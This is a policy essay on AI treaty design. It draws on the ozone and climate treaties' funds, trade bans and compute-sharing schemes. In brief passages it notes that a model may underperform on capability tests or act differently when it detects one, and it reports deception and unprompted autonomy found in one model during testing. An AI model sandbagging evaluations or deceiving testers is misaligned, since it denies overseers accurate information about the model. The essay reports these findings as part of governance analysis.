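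The duties in the table follow that division. A ban on forbidden work would start everywhere within a year, because it demands very little of a country where nobody does such work. Delaying incident teams is much less dangerous than delaying the ban, although it still leaves people in Kenya less protected. The right to plead inadequate help should also apply only to duties that can be delayed, such as setting up these teams. Otherwise a government could host a forbidden training run and blame a late aid payment.

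During their delay under the ozone treaty, Article 5 countries could increase their use of the controlled chemicals, but only up to 0.3 kilograms per person. An AI treaty could adopt a similar limit as another safeguard. It could excuse a state from setting up an inspectorate as long as it had no data centre above a certain size, and require the inspectorate to be in place before such a site opened. The state would then be exempt only while its data centres were too small to train a frontier model.

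A ceiling on data centres would do little about small models, however. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a dangerous model might eventually run on equipment well below any practical limit. The ceiling would have to fall over time, and would eventually cover ordinary business computers. A ban without inspectors would also stop only people who obey the law. Malawi, for example, could outlaw a dangerous open-weight model but would have no means of finding anyone who ran it. Other states therefore have a reason to help early, since giving Malawi a later deadline would not make the model any safer.

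### Keeping the classes up to date

Annex I was badly out of date within about fifteen years, and a list of AI states could be out of date before enough governments ratified it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh write that international negotiations usually take years, while developers update AI systems every month or even every week. Many diplomats drawing up a list of frontier states in 2022 would probably have included Britain because of DeepMind, and some might have left out China.

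Duties triggered by measured thresholds would stay current longer than duties assigned to named states, because a state would acquire a duty when one of its developers or data centres crossed a threshold. But thresholds can go out of date too. In 2023 the US government told developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and European legislators later presumed that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ posed systemic risk. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, below both thresholds, to train its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of late 2024.

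Tests of what a model can do would have a better chance of catching such a case, but a developer may train its model to do badly on a test, or the model may behave differently when it detects one. A treaty could therefore use the size of the site to trigger inspection duties, and both compute and test results to trigger frontier duties, with experts reviewing the thresholds at least once a year. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have repeatedly tightened their schedules as substitutes improved, so a working treaty can be revised regularly, although they never had to make revisions nearly this quickly.

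Governments would also have to agree in advance that the trigger applies automatically. Under the climate convention, a country could stay off the Annex I list by withholding its consent, and a state whose company was about to reach the AI frontier would be tempted to do the same. It might also claim that its tests were inconclusive, so an outside body would have to do the measuring, and the state would have to give that body access before the duties began.

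India would have good reason to examine such a rule closely. If an Indian company could reach the frontier and then take on the same duties as Google or DeepSeek, the treaty would avoid what India most dislikes about the nuclear one, a cutoff date that excludes it. If the treaty instead stopped all work beyond a certain level of ability, the United States and China could keep the strongest models they already had while Indian companies stayed behind.

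## How the ozone and climate treaties paid states to join and penalised those outside

India and China were still outside the ozone treaty when it took effect in 1989, even though it offered them an extra ten years to comply. Both joined in the early 1990s, after richer members had promised to pay for switching away from CFCs and had begun to restrict trade with outsiders. Climate negotiators later promised much larger sums but never agreed on a penalty for staying out. They have achieved less, partly because fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs.

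### Why a treaty may need both payments and penalties

No court or police force can make a government join a treaty or stop it from leaving, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing. Each government must do better by joining than by staying out, and members must be willing to carry out any punishment they threaten. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modelled such treaties and found that they can achieve little when many countries share the resource at stake.

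Suppose, as an invented example, that a country would have to spend 100 to comply with a treaty. Its compliance would bring benefits of 60 to its own people and 300 to people elsewhere. The world as a whole would gain 260, but the country itself would lose 40, so its government stays out. Write c for the cost of complying, b for the country's own benefit, s for what exclusion would cost it and p for the payment it receives. The government will join if

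p ≥ c − b − s

Without a penalty, the payment has to be at least 100 − 60 = 40. If members refuse to trade certain goods with outsiders, and this would cost the country 30, a payment of 10 is enough. Other countries gain 300 from its compliance, so any payment above the minimum and below 300 leaves both sides better off than if the country stays out. The table compares each result with a world that has no treaty.

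| Offer | Result if it joins | Result if it stays out | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment, no penalty | −40 | 0 | No |
| Payment of 40, no penalty | 0 | 0 | Just |
| No payment, penalty of 30 | −40 | −30 | No |
| Payment of 10, penalty of 30 | −30 | −30 | Just |
| Payment of 100, penalty of 30 | +60 | −30 | Yes |

A payment of 10 and a penalty of 30 would get the country to sign, but leave it 30 worse off than with no treaty. This is why Barrett (2000) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that penalties often need to be combined with payments to be fair. The ozone treaty came closest to the last row, because its members promised to cover poor countries' whole extra cost without subtracting what those countries would gain from a healthier ozone layer.

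Rich countries can also free-ride on one another's payments. If the newcomer needs 40 to comply and ten rich countries each gain 30 from its compliance, none would pay the 40 alone, and each would prefer that the other nine pay. Barrett concludes that payments by themselves have almost no effect on how much a treaty can achieve, because members then have to make one another pay. A penalty also helps with this problem, because if exclusion would cost the newcomer 30, a payment of 10 is enough, and any one of the ten would gain by paying it alone.

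A trade ban usually hurts the countries that impose it too, so outsiders may not believe the threat. Barrett thinks the ozone treaty's ban was believable because members feared "leakage", meaning that if they closed their CFC factories, factories in non-member countries could take over their customers. Members therefore had their own reasons to keep those factories' goods out.

### How India and China came to join

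China and India used few CFCs in the late 1980s, but China had twelve factories making them and India had four, according to Pfluger's *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010). Projections showed that growing demand in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four kept to the treaty's limits.

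China and India refused to sign unless rich countries paid all the extra costs. They pointed out that rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of its CFCs. India also worried about having to buy substitutes that only foreign companies could make, and Indian critics spoke of "green imperialism".

In London in June 1990, members amended the treaty to meet most of these demands. They created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the agreed incremental costs of developing ones, meaning the extra cost of complying compared with carrying on as before. Rich countries also had to take practical steps to transfer substitute technology on fair terms. At the same meeting, members added the Article 5 clause that ties compliance to this help.

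Members gave the fund $160 million for its first three years and agreed to add up to $80 million as more countries joined, mainly China and India. In June 1991 China announced it would join, and members raised the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. Seventeen countries had joined in the year since the London meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. India joined in 1992.

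The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* gives the current text of the Montreal Protocol's trade penalties for non-members. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. They also had to list products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, and stop buying those products from non-members. They could not provide new aid, credit or insurance for exporting CFC-making equipment to non-members. Members considered also banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but experts judged this impractical.

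The bans did not apply to a non-member that showed it kept within the treaty's limits on using and selling CFCs. A country that rejects a later amendment counts as a non-member for the chemicals in that amendment, so each amendment that adds chemicals renews the pressure to join. For HFCs, the ban on trade with such countries starts in 2033.

The bans worried China and India for different reasons. China wanted its refrigerator makers to stay competitive abroad. The money mattered more for Chinese firms that sold only at home, such as small foam makers, because they had no foreign customers pressing them to change. India had been planning to make and use more CFCs, but its potential export market shrank as other countries joined the treaty, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Two-thirds of India's CFC users were small or informal businesses,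 many of them barely profitable, and the government did not know how to find them all.

### How the ozone fund costs and pays for a project

A government that wants money from the fund first chooses one of four agencies to prepare its request: the World Bank or the UN's development, environment or industrial development body. The fund's secretariat reviews the request, and a committee with equal numbers from rich and developing countries decides. *Funding for Good* (Birmpili, 2023), a presentation by the head of the secretariat, explains that the fund pays for the most cost-effective way of complying, which may not be the one a factory owner prefers.

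An invented refrigerator factory that uses 50 tonnes of CFCs a year shows how the calculation works.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Equipment for the substitute chemicals | $500,000 |
| Training and trials | $50,000 |
| Extra cost of the new chemicals at first | $100,000 |
| Savings on electricity | −$80,000 |
| Incremental cost | $570,000 |

This comes to $11.40 for each kilogram of CFCs. The fund set a ceiling for every industry, and for household refrigerators it was $13.76 per kilogram, so the project would qualify. If a company from a rich country owned a fifth of the factory, the fund would pay a fifth less, or $456,000. The owner would have to destroy the old equipment and pay for any increase in capacity.

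The fund later moved from funding single factories to funding plans for whole countries. A government agrees to a yearly limit on its national use of a chemical, and the fund pays each instalment after the government reports its figures, in many cases only after an independent check. The agencies must return unspent money within a year of finishing a project. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million in this way to close their CFC factories gradually.

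### What the ozone fund achieved

Rich countries had paid $4.4 billion into the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund by May 2023, and the fund had passed on $3.6 billion to 144 developing countries, according to *Ambitious Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund for Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Dreyfus, Wei and colleagues, 2023). The money helped more than 4,500 businesses change their equipment or products. It also paid for an ozone office in every developing member's government and for training 64,000 customs officers and 260,000 technicians.

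Dreyfus and colleagues credit the fund with avoiding greenhouse gases equal to 51 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, at a cost of 7 cents a tonne ($3.6 billion divided by 51 billion). That figure leaves out what companies and their customers spent, and the 51 billion tonnes may include cuts that trade bans and cheaper substitutes would have produced anyway. Dreyfus and colleagues were also arguing for a larger fund. But even if the real cost were a hundred times higher, $7 a tonne would be low compared with the price of a European Union permit to emit one tonne, which was more than €100 in February 2023.

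Paying in instalments also let members withhold money. After the unexplained CFC emissions that scientists traced largely to eastern China, the fund's committee cut its agreed funding for China by $252.7 million. Rich countries have broken promises too. In 1992, France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were behind on their payments, according to India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*.

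The Multilateral Fund reports that its budget stayed between $450 million and $573 million for every three-year period from 1994 to 2023. Inflation therefore reduced what it could buy. Members then had to pay for phasing out HCFCs and introducing the first limits on HFCs at the same time. The treaty's expert panel estimated that this would cost at least $1 billion from 2024 to 2026, and members provided $965 million.

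The next budget fell well short of the expert panel's estimate. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier periods, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The panel had put the need at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026), so the budget covers between 41% and 57% of it. The secretariat calls the support adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates said it did not match their countries' real needs.

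Compliance has not suffered so far. Almost all members have met their first HFC targets, and the fund has approved $174.5 million for initial HFC plans in 91 countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The new budget will have to support more demanding targets in 2029, when most developing countries must make their first actual cut in HFCs.

### Payments, trade bans and cheap substitutes

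The 1987 treaty included trade bans, but India and China did not join until they were offered money, which suggests that the bans alone were not enough. But the import ban started only in 1990 and the export ban was due in 1993, so India joined just as the penalties for staying out were about to increase. Both governments also had a reason to hold out once they expected an offer, even if the bans alone would eventually have forced them to join. The payments and the bans came so close together that nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

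Pfluger concludes that both countries joined mainly for the payments, and that India also wanted to avoid sanctions. The game-theory paper *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that developing countries had a strong bargaining position and could have got more. It also treats their ten-year delay as a cause of instability in the agreement.

Cheap substitutes made all of this easier. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, calls the starting conditions "unusually favorable". Ozone loss causes fatal skin cancers, so the damage was large, and replacing CFCs cost little. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market when it closed the old one. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared CFC emissions with and without cooperation and found that the treaty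 had a real effect, although some economists have argued that it only formalised what governments would have done anyway.

Cheap substitutes probably explain why rich countries were willing to lead and why the bill was small enough for them to pay. They explain less about an Indian workshop that feared bankruptcy if it had to buy new equipment, for which the money was probably decisive. The threat of trade restrictions also helped keep members compliant after they joined. When Russia warned in the 1990s that it would miss its deadline, other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that this worked. Russia also received foreign money to close its CFC factories.

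### How a climate scheme paid too much

The best-known waste of money came from the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, which let companies in rich countries meet part of their obligations by buying credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. Some of the most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the coolant HCFC-22. HFC-23 is one of the most powerful greenhouse gases, and a factory can burn it cheaply.

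The scheme treated one tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At €10 per credit, a factory earned €117,000 for every tonne it burned. A typical factory produced about 30 kilograms of HFC-23 with each tonne of coolant, so the credits brought in about €3,500 per tonne of coolant, roughly twice the coolant's sale price. This gave the owner a reason to make more coolant than anyone needed, or to run the factory in a way that produced more waste gas.

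Barrett cites research by the lawyer Michael Wara as evidence that the scheme may have increased HFC production. Wara estimated that burning the gas would cost less than €100 million in total, while buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for the credits. The European Union stopped accepting credits from these projects in 2013.

The ozone fund avoided this mistake by paying what a change cost, so a factory owner could not profit much from creating extra pollution and then cleaning it up. But this did not make all reporting honest, and in November 2026 the ozone treaty's members were still discussing why the atmosphere contains more HFC-23 than countries' reports can account for.

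### What rich countries promised under the climate treaties

At the Copenhagen summit of 2009, rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. By the OECD's count, they raised $83 billion in 2020 and first passed the target in 2022, with $116 billion. Oxfam, the development charity, put the real value of the 2022 money at no more than $35 billion. Most of the public money was loans, which the OECD counts in full even though borrowers must repay them, and Oxfam thought some projects had little to do with the climate. The promise included no accounting rules and no set contribution for each rich country, so nobody could say that any single government had broken it.

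In Baku in 2024, governments set a new goal of $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035, with rich countries taking the lead. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion a year, and India's delegate called the result "an optical illusion". The decision only calls on everyone to work towards the larger amount.

Several donors have since cut their spending. *Multilateral climate funds* (Eckstein, 2026) reports that Germany missed its commitment of €6 billion in 2025. The Adaptation Fund, which helps countries prepare for climate damage, has missed its target of $300 million a year since 2022. It received pledges of about $135 million at the 2025 climate summit, according to IIED's *Putting pledges into practice*. *GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that when the board of the much larger Green Climate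 Fund began its next round of fundraising in July 2026, members from rich and developing countries argued heatedly because the rich countries' members wanted more states to contribute.

The gap is widest at the fund for loss and damage, which governments agreed to create in 2022 to help countries after climate disasters. It had $817 million in pledges, of which only $16 million came in 2025, according to Climate Funds Update (2026). The fund set aside $250 million for its start-up phase, but by the end of June 2026 it had received 176 requests worth $2.8 billion. At its July meeting, the board did not consider the first four requests that were ready for a decision, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, according to Third World Network (2026). Almost four years after the agreement, the fund had not approved any projects from this phase.

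Late money can directly lead to smaller emissions cuts, because many developing countries have made part of their Paris targets conditional on receiving help. Its effect on trust is harder to measure, since a government that wants to keep burning coal also gains from complaining about finance. The climate summit in Antalya in November 2026 failed to agree on its main "pact" (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026), but money was not the immediate cause. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) write in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that many developing countries were ready to accept the text despite its weak provisions on finance. They blame the European Union for insisting on a reference to the shift away from fossil fuels. Their publisher, Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries, and European negotiators would probably give a different account.

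Developing countries also complained in Antalya about the European Union's carbon border levy, a charge on imports such as steel and cement that reflects the emissions from making them. The levy is the closest thing in climate policy to the ozone treaty's trade bans, but the EU adopted it alone, and no fund covers the extra costs of a steelmaker in Mozambique or India. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) had warned that strong trade restrictions to protect the climate might lack credibility and legitimacy. Such restrictions are also harder to apply than the ozone bans, because customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs but cannot tell from a steel beam how much coal was used to make it.

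### Leaving without a penalty

As a penalty, Kyoto required countries that missed their targets to make up the shortfall, plus another 30%, in the next period. Barrett (2009) explains that this had no effect because a government could threaten to stay out of the next period unless it got a target loose enough to absorb the penalty. The penalty could also become binding only through an amendment, which any country could decline to ratify. Canada's emissions up to 2006 were 28% above its target. In 2011 its government announced that it would leave the protocol, and it faced no penalty.

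The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, also without a penalty. Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered the government to leave the 1992 climate convention, a withdrawal that takes effect a year after formal notice. The US Treasury also withdrew from the Green Climate Fund, to which earlier American governments had pledged $6 billion and paid $2 billion. Developing countries therefore lost a major donor while other donors were making cuts.

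Trump's January list of 66 organisations and treaties to leave did not include the Montreal Protocol. Leaving it would cost American business more than leaving those on the list, because Article 4 would require the remaining members to stop trading the chemicals the treaty controls with American companies.

### The conditions under which payments worked

The ozone fund, the Kyoto credits for HFC-23 and the general promises of climate finance differ in four ways that help explain their results.

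| | Ozone fund | Kyoto credits for HFC-23 | Climate finance promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable act to pay for | Yes, tonnes of a chemical phased out | Yes, but factories could create more to destroy | Often unclear |
| Modest extra cost | Yes | Yes, but buyers paid far more than the cost | No |
| Credible payers | Mostly, with a set share for each country | Yes, companies that needed the credits | No, the money was late and disputed |
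| Penalty for staying out | Trade bans | None | None |

A closed CFC factory is easy to check because an inspector can see that its equipment is gone. National totals are harder to check, and even the ozone treaty has monitoring gaps. In November 2026, its members failed to agree on terms for new air-monitoring stations, which scientists need most in the global south, partly because possible host countries worried about legal liability. Loss and damage money does not depend on any act by the country that receives it. It is compensation meant to help people after a flood or a storm, so its effect on emissions is a poor measure of its success.

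The ozone fund's budget was less than $200 million a year for most of its existence, and the Baku goal for climate finance is more than 1,500 times larger. Finance ministers can agree to small sums with little public debate, and voters rarely notice them. A government that promises billions has to defend the promise at every election, and its successor may cancel it.

Predictable shares also made rich countries' promises to pay into the ozone fund more credible. Each country's contribution follows the scale that the UN uses for its own budget, and members renegotiate the total every three years using an expert estimate. A country that falls behind is therefore easy to identify. But in the 2026 round, members agreed to pay far less in total than the experts had recommended.

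The trade bans were narrow enough for members to enforce. They were also hard to call unfair, because the fund covered poorer countries' costs and any outsider could avoid the bans by complying. Members have rarely had to use them. Every UN member state now belongs to the treaty, so the threat of a ban mainly discourages members from leaving.

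## What could be offered in return for cooperation on AI

The ozone fund could pay for results because an inspector can see that a CFC factory has closed. Paying states to cooperate on AI requires finding actions that are about as easy to check. The payment also must not spread the dangerous systems that the bargain is meant to contain.

### What states without frontier AI could sell

| Act | Can others measure it? | Main cost to the state |
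|---|---|---|
| Refusing to host unlicensed training | Yes for very large sites, hardly at all for small ones | Lost rent and investment, or almost nothing if no developer wants to come |
| Inspecting data centres | Yes, though the quality of an inspection is harder to judge | Inspectors' pay, and customers who move to a laxer host |
| Reporting AI incidents | Partly, because a state that reports nothing may be safe or silent | A response team, and some embarrassment |
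| Enforcing export rules on chips | Partly, because officials can count the chips they seize but not those they miss | Customs staff, lost trade and friction with China |
| Forgoing a national frontier programme | Yes, as long as training needs a very large site | An unknown amount of future income and power |

Most states have no frontier training to refuse. No developer is likely to train a frontier model in Malawi, for example, so paying Malawi to turn one away would change nothing. If payers rewarded only states that had received an offer, governments could invite developers in order to collect the money, much as Kyoto credits for destroying HFC-23 gave factory owners a reason to make more of it. It makes more sense to ask every state to ban frontier training without payment, and to pay states that host data centres, such as Malaysia, for inspecting them. Inspectors' wages are easier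 to calculate than lost business, because Malaysia cannot prove which companies would otherwise have come.

Paying for each incident report would encourage trivial ones, while rewarding a clean record would discourage reporting altogether. It would be better to fund a working team and test it with surprise drills. A team of fifteen people earning $40,000 a year each, with $400,000 a year for equipment and training, would cost $1 million a year, so twenty low-income countries could each have one for $20 million a year.

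Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for exporting advanced American AI chips or moving them through its ports. An inspector can later check that the chips are at the location listed on the permit, but nobody can count the chips that were smuggled out. Enforcement also reduces Malaysia's trade somewhat and may annoy China, its largest trading partner.

### Why a frontier state might pay

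*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses "benefit sharing" to mean any effort to widen or speed up other countries' access to what AI produces. It identifies three motives for sharing: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination (a country's ability to build, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values), and the interests of the states that share.

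A frontier state might share the benefits of AI to discourage rivals from racing, protect itself from attacks that cross borders, or gain diplomatic support and customers. It might also offer benefits to countries that adopt safety standards, and only this motive makes sharing an exchange for cooperation. Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s, is a model for such an offer because it provided civilian nuclear technology alongside controls on weapons.

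These motives can conflict. If the United States subsidises Kenya's use of American models, Kenya's economy may grow and American companies will gain a market, but Kenya will also depend more on decisions made in Washington. Conditions create another difficulty, because a donor who is buying cooperation has to be willing to stop paying when a government votes against the donor's position on AI, and a donor who wants to reduce poverty has no reason to do that.

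### What the payment could consist of

Dennis and colleagues divide the options into providing resources for building AI, giving access to finished systems, and sharing the money that AI earns.

Access to finished AI systems is the simplest thing to offer. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Developers could charge less there, as Netflix does, although customers in rich countries might use a virtual private network to get the lower price. But people in most countries can already buy the leading models or download open-weight ones, so ordinary access is a weak inducement. A government would give up more for access to a model that has not been released, but developers usually hold a model back because it is dangerous.

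Compute is more flexible because the recipient can use it to train, adapt or run a model. Donors could build a shared computing facility, as European governments did for particle physics at CERN, or pay for time on a commercial cloud. Compute is of little use without data, skilled people and an internet connection, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

People trained in AI may leave the country. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that in 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there, so a training programme that doesn't lead to local jobs may mostly supply American laboratories. Training people to test models is more likely to benefit both sides. The UN's scientific panel recommends test sets written with native speakers, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. A test set in Amharic would show Ethiopia's health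 ministry whether a product works and show the developer where its safeguards fail. Training people to test for dangerous abilities needs more care, because they would also learn how to bring out those abilities in a model.

Money lets recipients choose what they need, but the more ambitious schemes for sharing AI revenue would pay late or not at all. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to give away part of any profit above a very high threshold. If the threshold were 1% of world output, a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed roughly $1.2 trillion, several times what any company earns now. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap in 2025. A public fund could instead buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Governments could also tax the companies and raise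 their aid budgets, but only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023.

Almost every country would welcome protection against AI-enabled attacks. A developer could use its own model to find security flaws in a country's hospital software and send back patches, without giving the country access to the model. The country would also need staff to install the patches quickly. The giver benefits too, since malicious code that starts in one country's hospitals can spread to another's. Dennis and colleagues compare this help to the satellite tracking data that the United States shares, even with China, to prevent collisions. But few governments would believe a threat to withhold help that also protects the giver, so offering it provides little bargaining power.

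### When the payment spreads the danger

A bargain over catastrophic risk is meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them, but some of the most attractive offers would spread those capabilities. A model that helps Indonesia's cyber agency find vulnerabilities in its own networks can also find them in other people's. If Indonesia receives the model's weights and a thief copies them, nobody can retrieve the copies.

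Sharing technology can also bring new competitors to the frontier, though paying countries to stay out could prevent this. Suppose a country would have to spend 100 to race for a prize worth 1,000, with a 5% chance of winning. The expected prize is 50, so it stays out. If a rival shares technology that raises the chance to 15%, the expected prize rises to 150 and racing becomes worthwhile. A payment of 60, made only if the country stays out, would exceed the expected net gain of 50 from racing. Dennis and colleagues note that more competitors may also mean less testing, since each developer fears losing customers to a less careful one.

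| Payment | Could it spread dangerous abilities? | Can the giver take it back? | How far the recipient depends on the giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs and help installing them | Little | No | Low |
| Narrow tools, such as one that spots crop disease | Little | Only if the giver runs them | Low to medium |
| Money | Only if the recipient buys chips or models with it | No, but the giver can stop later instalments | Medium |
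| Hosted access, with the weights on the developer's servers | Somewhat, though the developer can watch for misuse | Yes, at once | High |
| Time on a foreign cloud | Somewhat, though the provider can check what kind of work it is | Yes, at once | High |
| Chips on the recipient's territory | More | No, but the giver can refuse spares and replacements | Medium |
| Model weights | Most | No | Low, until the model is out of date |

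The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) reports that experts at an Oxford workshop suggested a compromise in which model weights are shared under open licences with safeguards. A licence may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it will not stop a criminal who already has the weights. Hosted access is much safer because the developer can limit changes to the model, refuse harmful requests and close accounts.

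The power to close an account also makes hosted access risky for the recipient. A tax office that reorganises its work around a foreign model and then loses access is worse off than if it had never had the model. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could exploit this by threatening to withdraw access unless the other government changes an unrelated policy. It could also restrict a technology that companies would have sold anyway, then present an exemption as a generous offer.

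A contract could reduce this danger by letting the developer close a single account immediately if it saw misuse, but requiring several months' notice before it cut off a whole country. The notice requirement would hold only as long as the developer's own government allowed the developer to honor it.

### What hosted access was worth in June 2026

By April 2026 Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to 12 partners (mainly American technology companies and banks) and more than 40 other organisations so they could repair their own systems. Chatham House reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also got access, and that OpenAI offered its own cyber model to the European Commission and to individual defenders whose identity it had checked. Most other governments and central banks had nothing comparable.

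On 2 June Anthropic extended access to the next version, Mythos 5, to organisations including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*. Ten days later the US Commerce Department issued the directive that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and a second model, Fable 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the directive as applying to any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". The order made no exception for citizens of allied countries or Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

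The Commerce Department withdrew the restriction in a letter dated 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say the reason the government gave for the restriction turned out to be overstated.

The European agencies probably lost little, because the interruption was short and they had used Mythos 5 for only ten days. But they had done nothing to cause it, and they lost access even though they were allies. If the EU had agreed to inspect data centres in exchange for access, it would have been carrying out inspections while receiving nothing in return.

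The next interruption could last longer. In June, American customers lost access to the models too, so they had reason to want a quick settlement. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Once developers have such controls, the government could cut off only foreigners, and few American customers would notice. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, so Anthropic was not the only developer affected.

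Access to a model also gives a government no control over how the developer trains it. In July the British institute found signs of deception and unprompted autonomy in Mythos 5 during cyber testing. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey cite this finding as a reason for governments to want a say in training as well as access.

### The proposed global fund

The UN is trying to arrange a payment that would not depend on one company or government. Its High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed a global fund in 2024. In a report the next year, the Secretary-General warned that countries without investment could become mere consumers of AI, or suppliers of resources for it. The report's options for raising and spending the money, summarised in Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, include grants that depend on results, bonds that raise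 money now against donors' later pledges, and debt relief for governments that spend the savings on AI skills. All contributions would be voluntary.

In February 2026 António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for skills, data, affordable compute and what he called inclusive ecosystems. In a speech published by the United Nations, he described the sum as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. Spread over three years and 130 developing countries, it would come to about $7.7 million per country per year, enough for an incident team and a good training programme but not for a large data centre.

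Progress on the global AI fund has been slow. The UN's progress page, *Objective 5.9*, lists the delivery of the financing report as the completed milestone. In July 2026 Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The South Centre was still asking governments to establish it in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). No government appears to have pledged money. A related network for sharing AI skills is further along, and more than 20 countries, including China, have nominated training centres.

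Guterres described the fund as help with development and attached no safety duties to it. That probably makes the fund easier for governments such as Nigeria's to support. It also means a donor who wants data-centre inspections in return would have to negotiate for them separately.

### What nine existing funds suggest about its design

Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, a study from Oxford University, looked for lessons in older development funds. After a broad review of how donors pay for health, climate, infrastructure and technology, they compared nine cases in detail:

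- **Health:** Gavi, which buys vaccines, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and the Global Financing Facility
- **Environment and energy:** the Green Climate Fund, the Global Environment Facility, the Adaptation Fund and the Just Transition Transaction
- **Infrastructure and technology:** the Global Infrastructure Facility and the UN Technology Bank

The funds were deliberately chosen to differ in purpose and structure. A feature that appears in both successful vaccine programmes and successful climate programmes is less likely to be peculiar to vaccines.

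Velasco and colleagues conclude that the better funds divide power, let recipient countries set priorities, promise money for several years, measure results and check for fraud. At the Global Environment Facility, for example, a decision needs the support of 60% of member countries and of countries that provide 60% of the money. For AI, they suggest that no donor should have more than 20% of the votes, and that donors should commit money for three to five years. A country would submit a plan, independent experts would review it, and the fund would pay for the first twelve months, then check progress before releasing more.

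They also warn that companies with a seat on a fund's board may protect their own interests, as they say drug makers did at Gavi by obscuring prices. They add that dependence on a few donors can distort priorities, and that in Liberia the indicators donors chose displaced local health targets. As evidence of such dependence, they note that 50 donors gave 92% of the money in one Global Fund round, but this is weak evidence because 50 is a fairly large number of donors.

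Velasco and colleagues describe their conclusions as hypotheses that nobody has yet tested on AI funding. Their cases also show that good design does not guarantee money. The Adaptation Fund, whose balanced board they praise, keeps missing its fundraising target. They are designing a fund to build AI industries, so they would measure outcomes such as the share of workers in AI jobs and how fully countries use their computers. A fund that paid for safety could keep the instalments and the independent review, but it would have to measure inspections and incident drills instead.

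### Shared regional compute

According to Xinhua, participants at the Bridgetown summit in November 2026 proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of compute through shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI. A pool of 1,000 chips at $40,000 each would cost $40 million, excluding the building and electricity. It would be useful for adapting and running models but far too small to train a frontier model.

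Such a pool could reward Caribbean governments with compute and also provide one form of the cooperation sought from them, because a single site with known users is much easier to inspect than chips scattered among many companies. A foreign government could not switch the pool off as easily as a hosted model, though it could block the supply of spare parts. Someone could still use the pool to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the operators would have to know their users and check the largest computing jobs.

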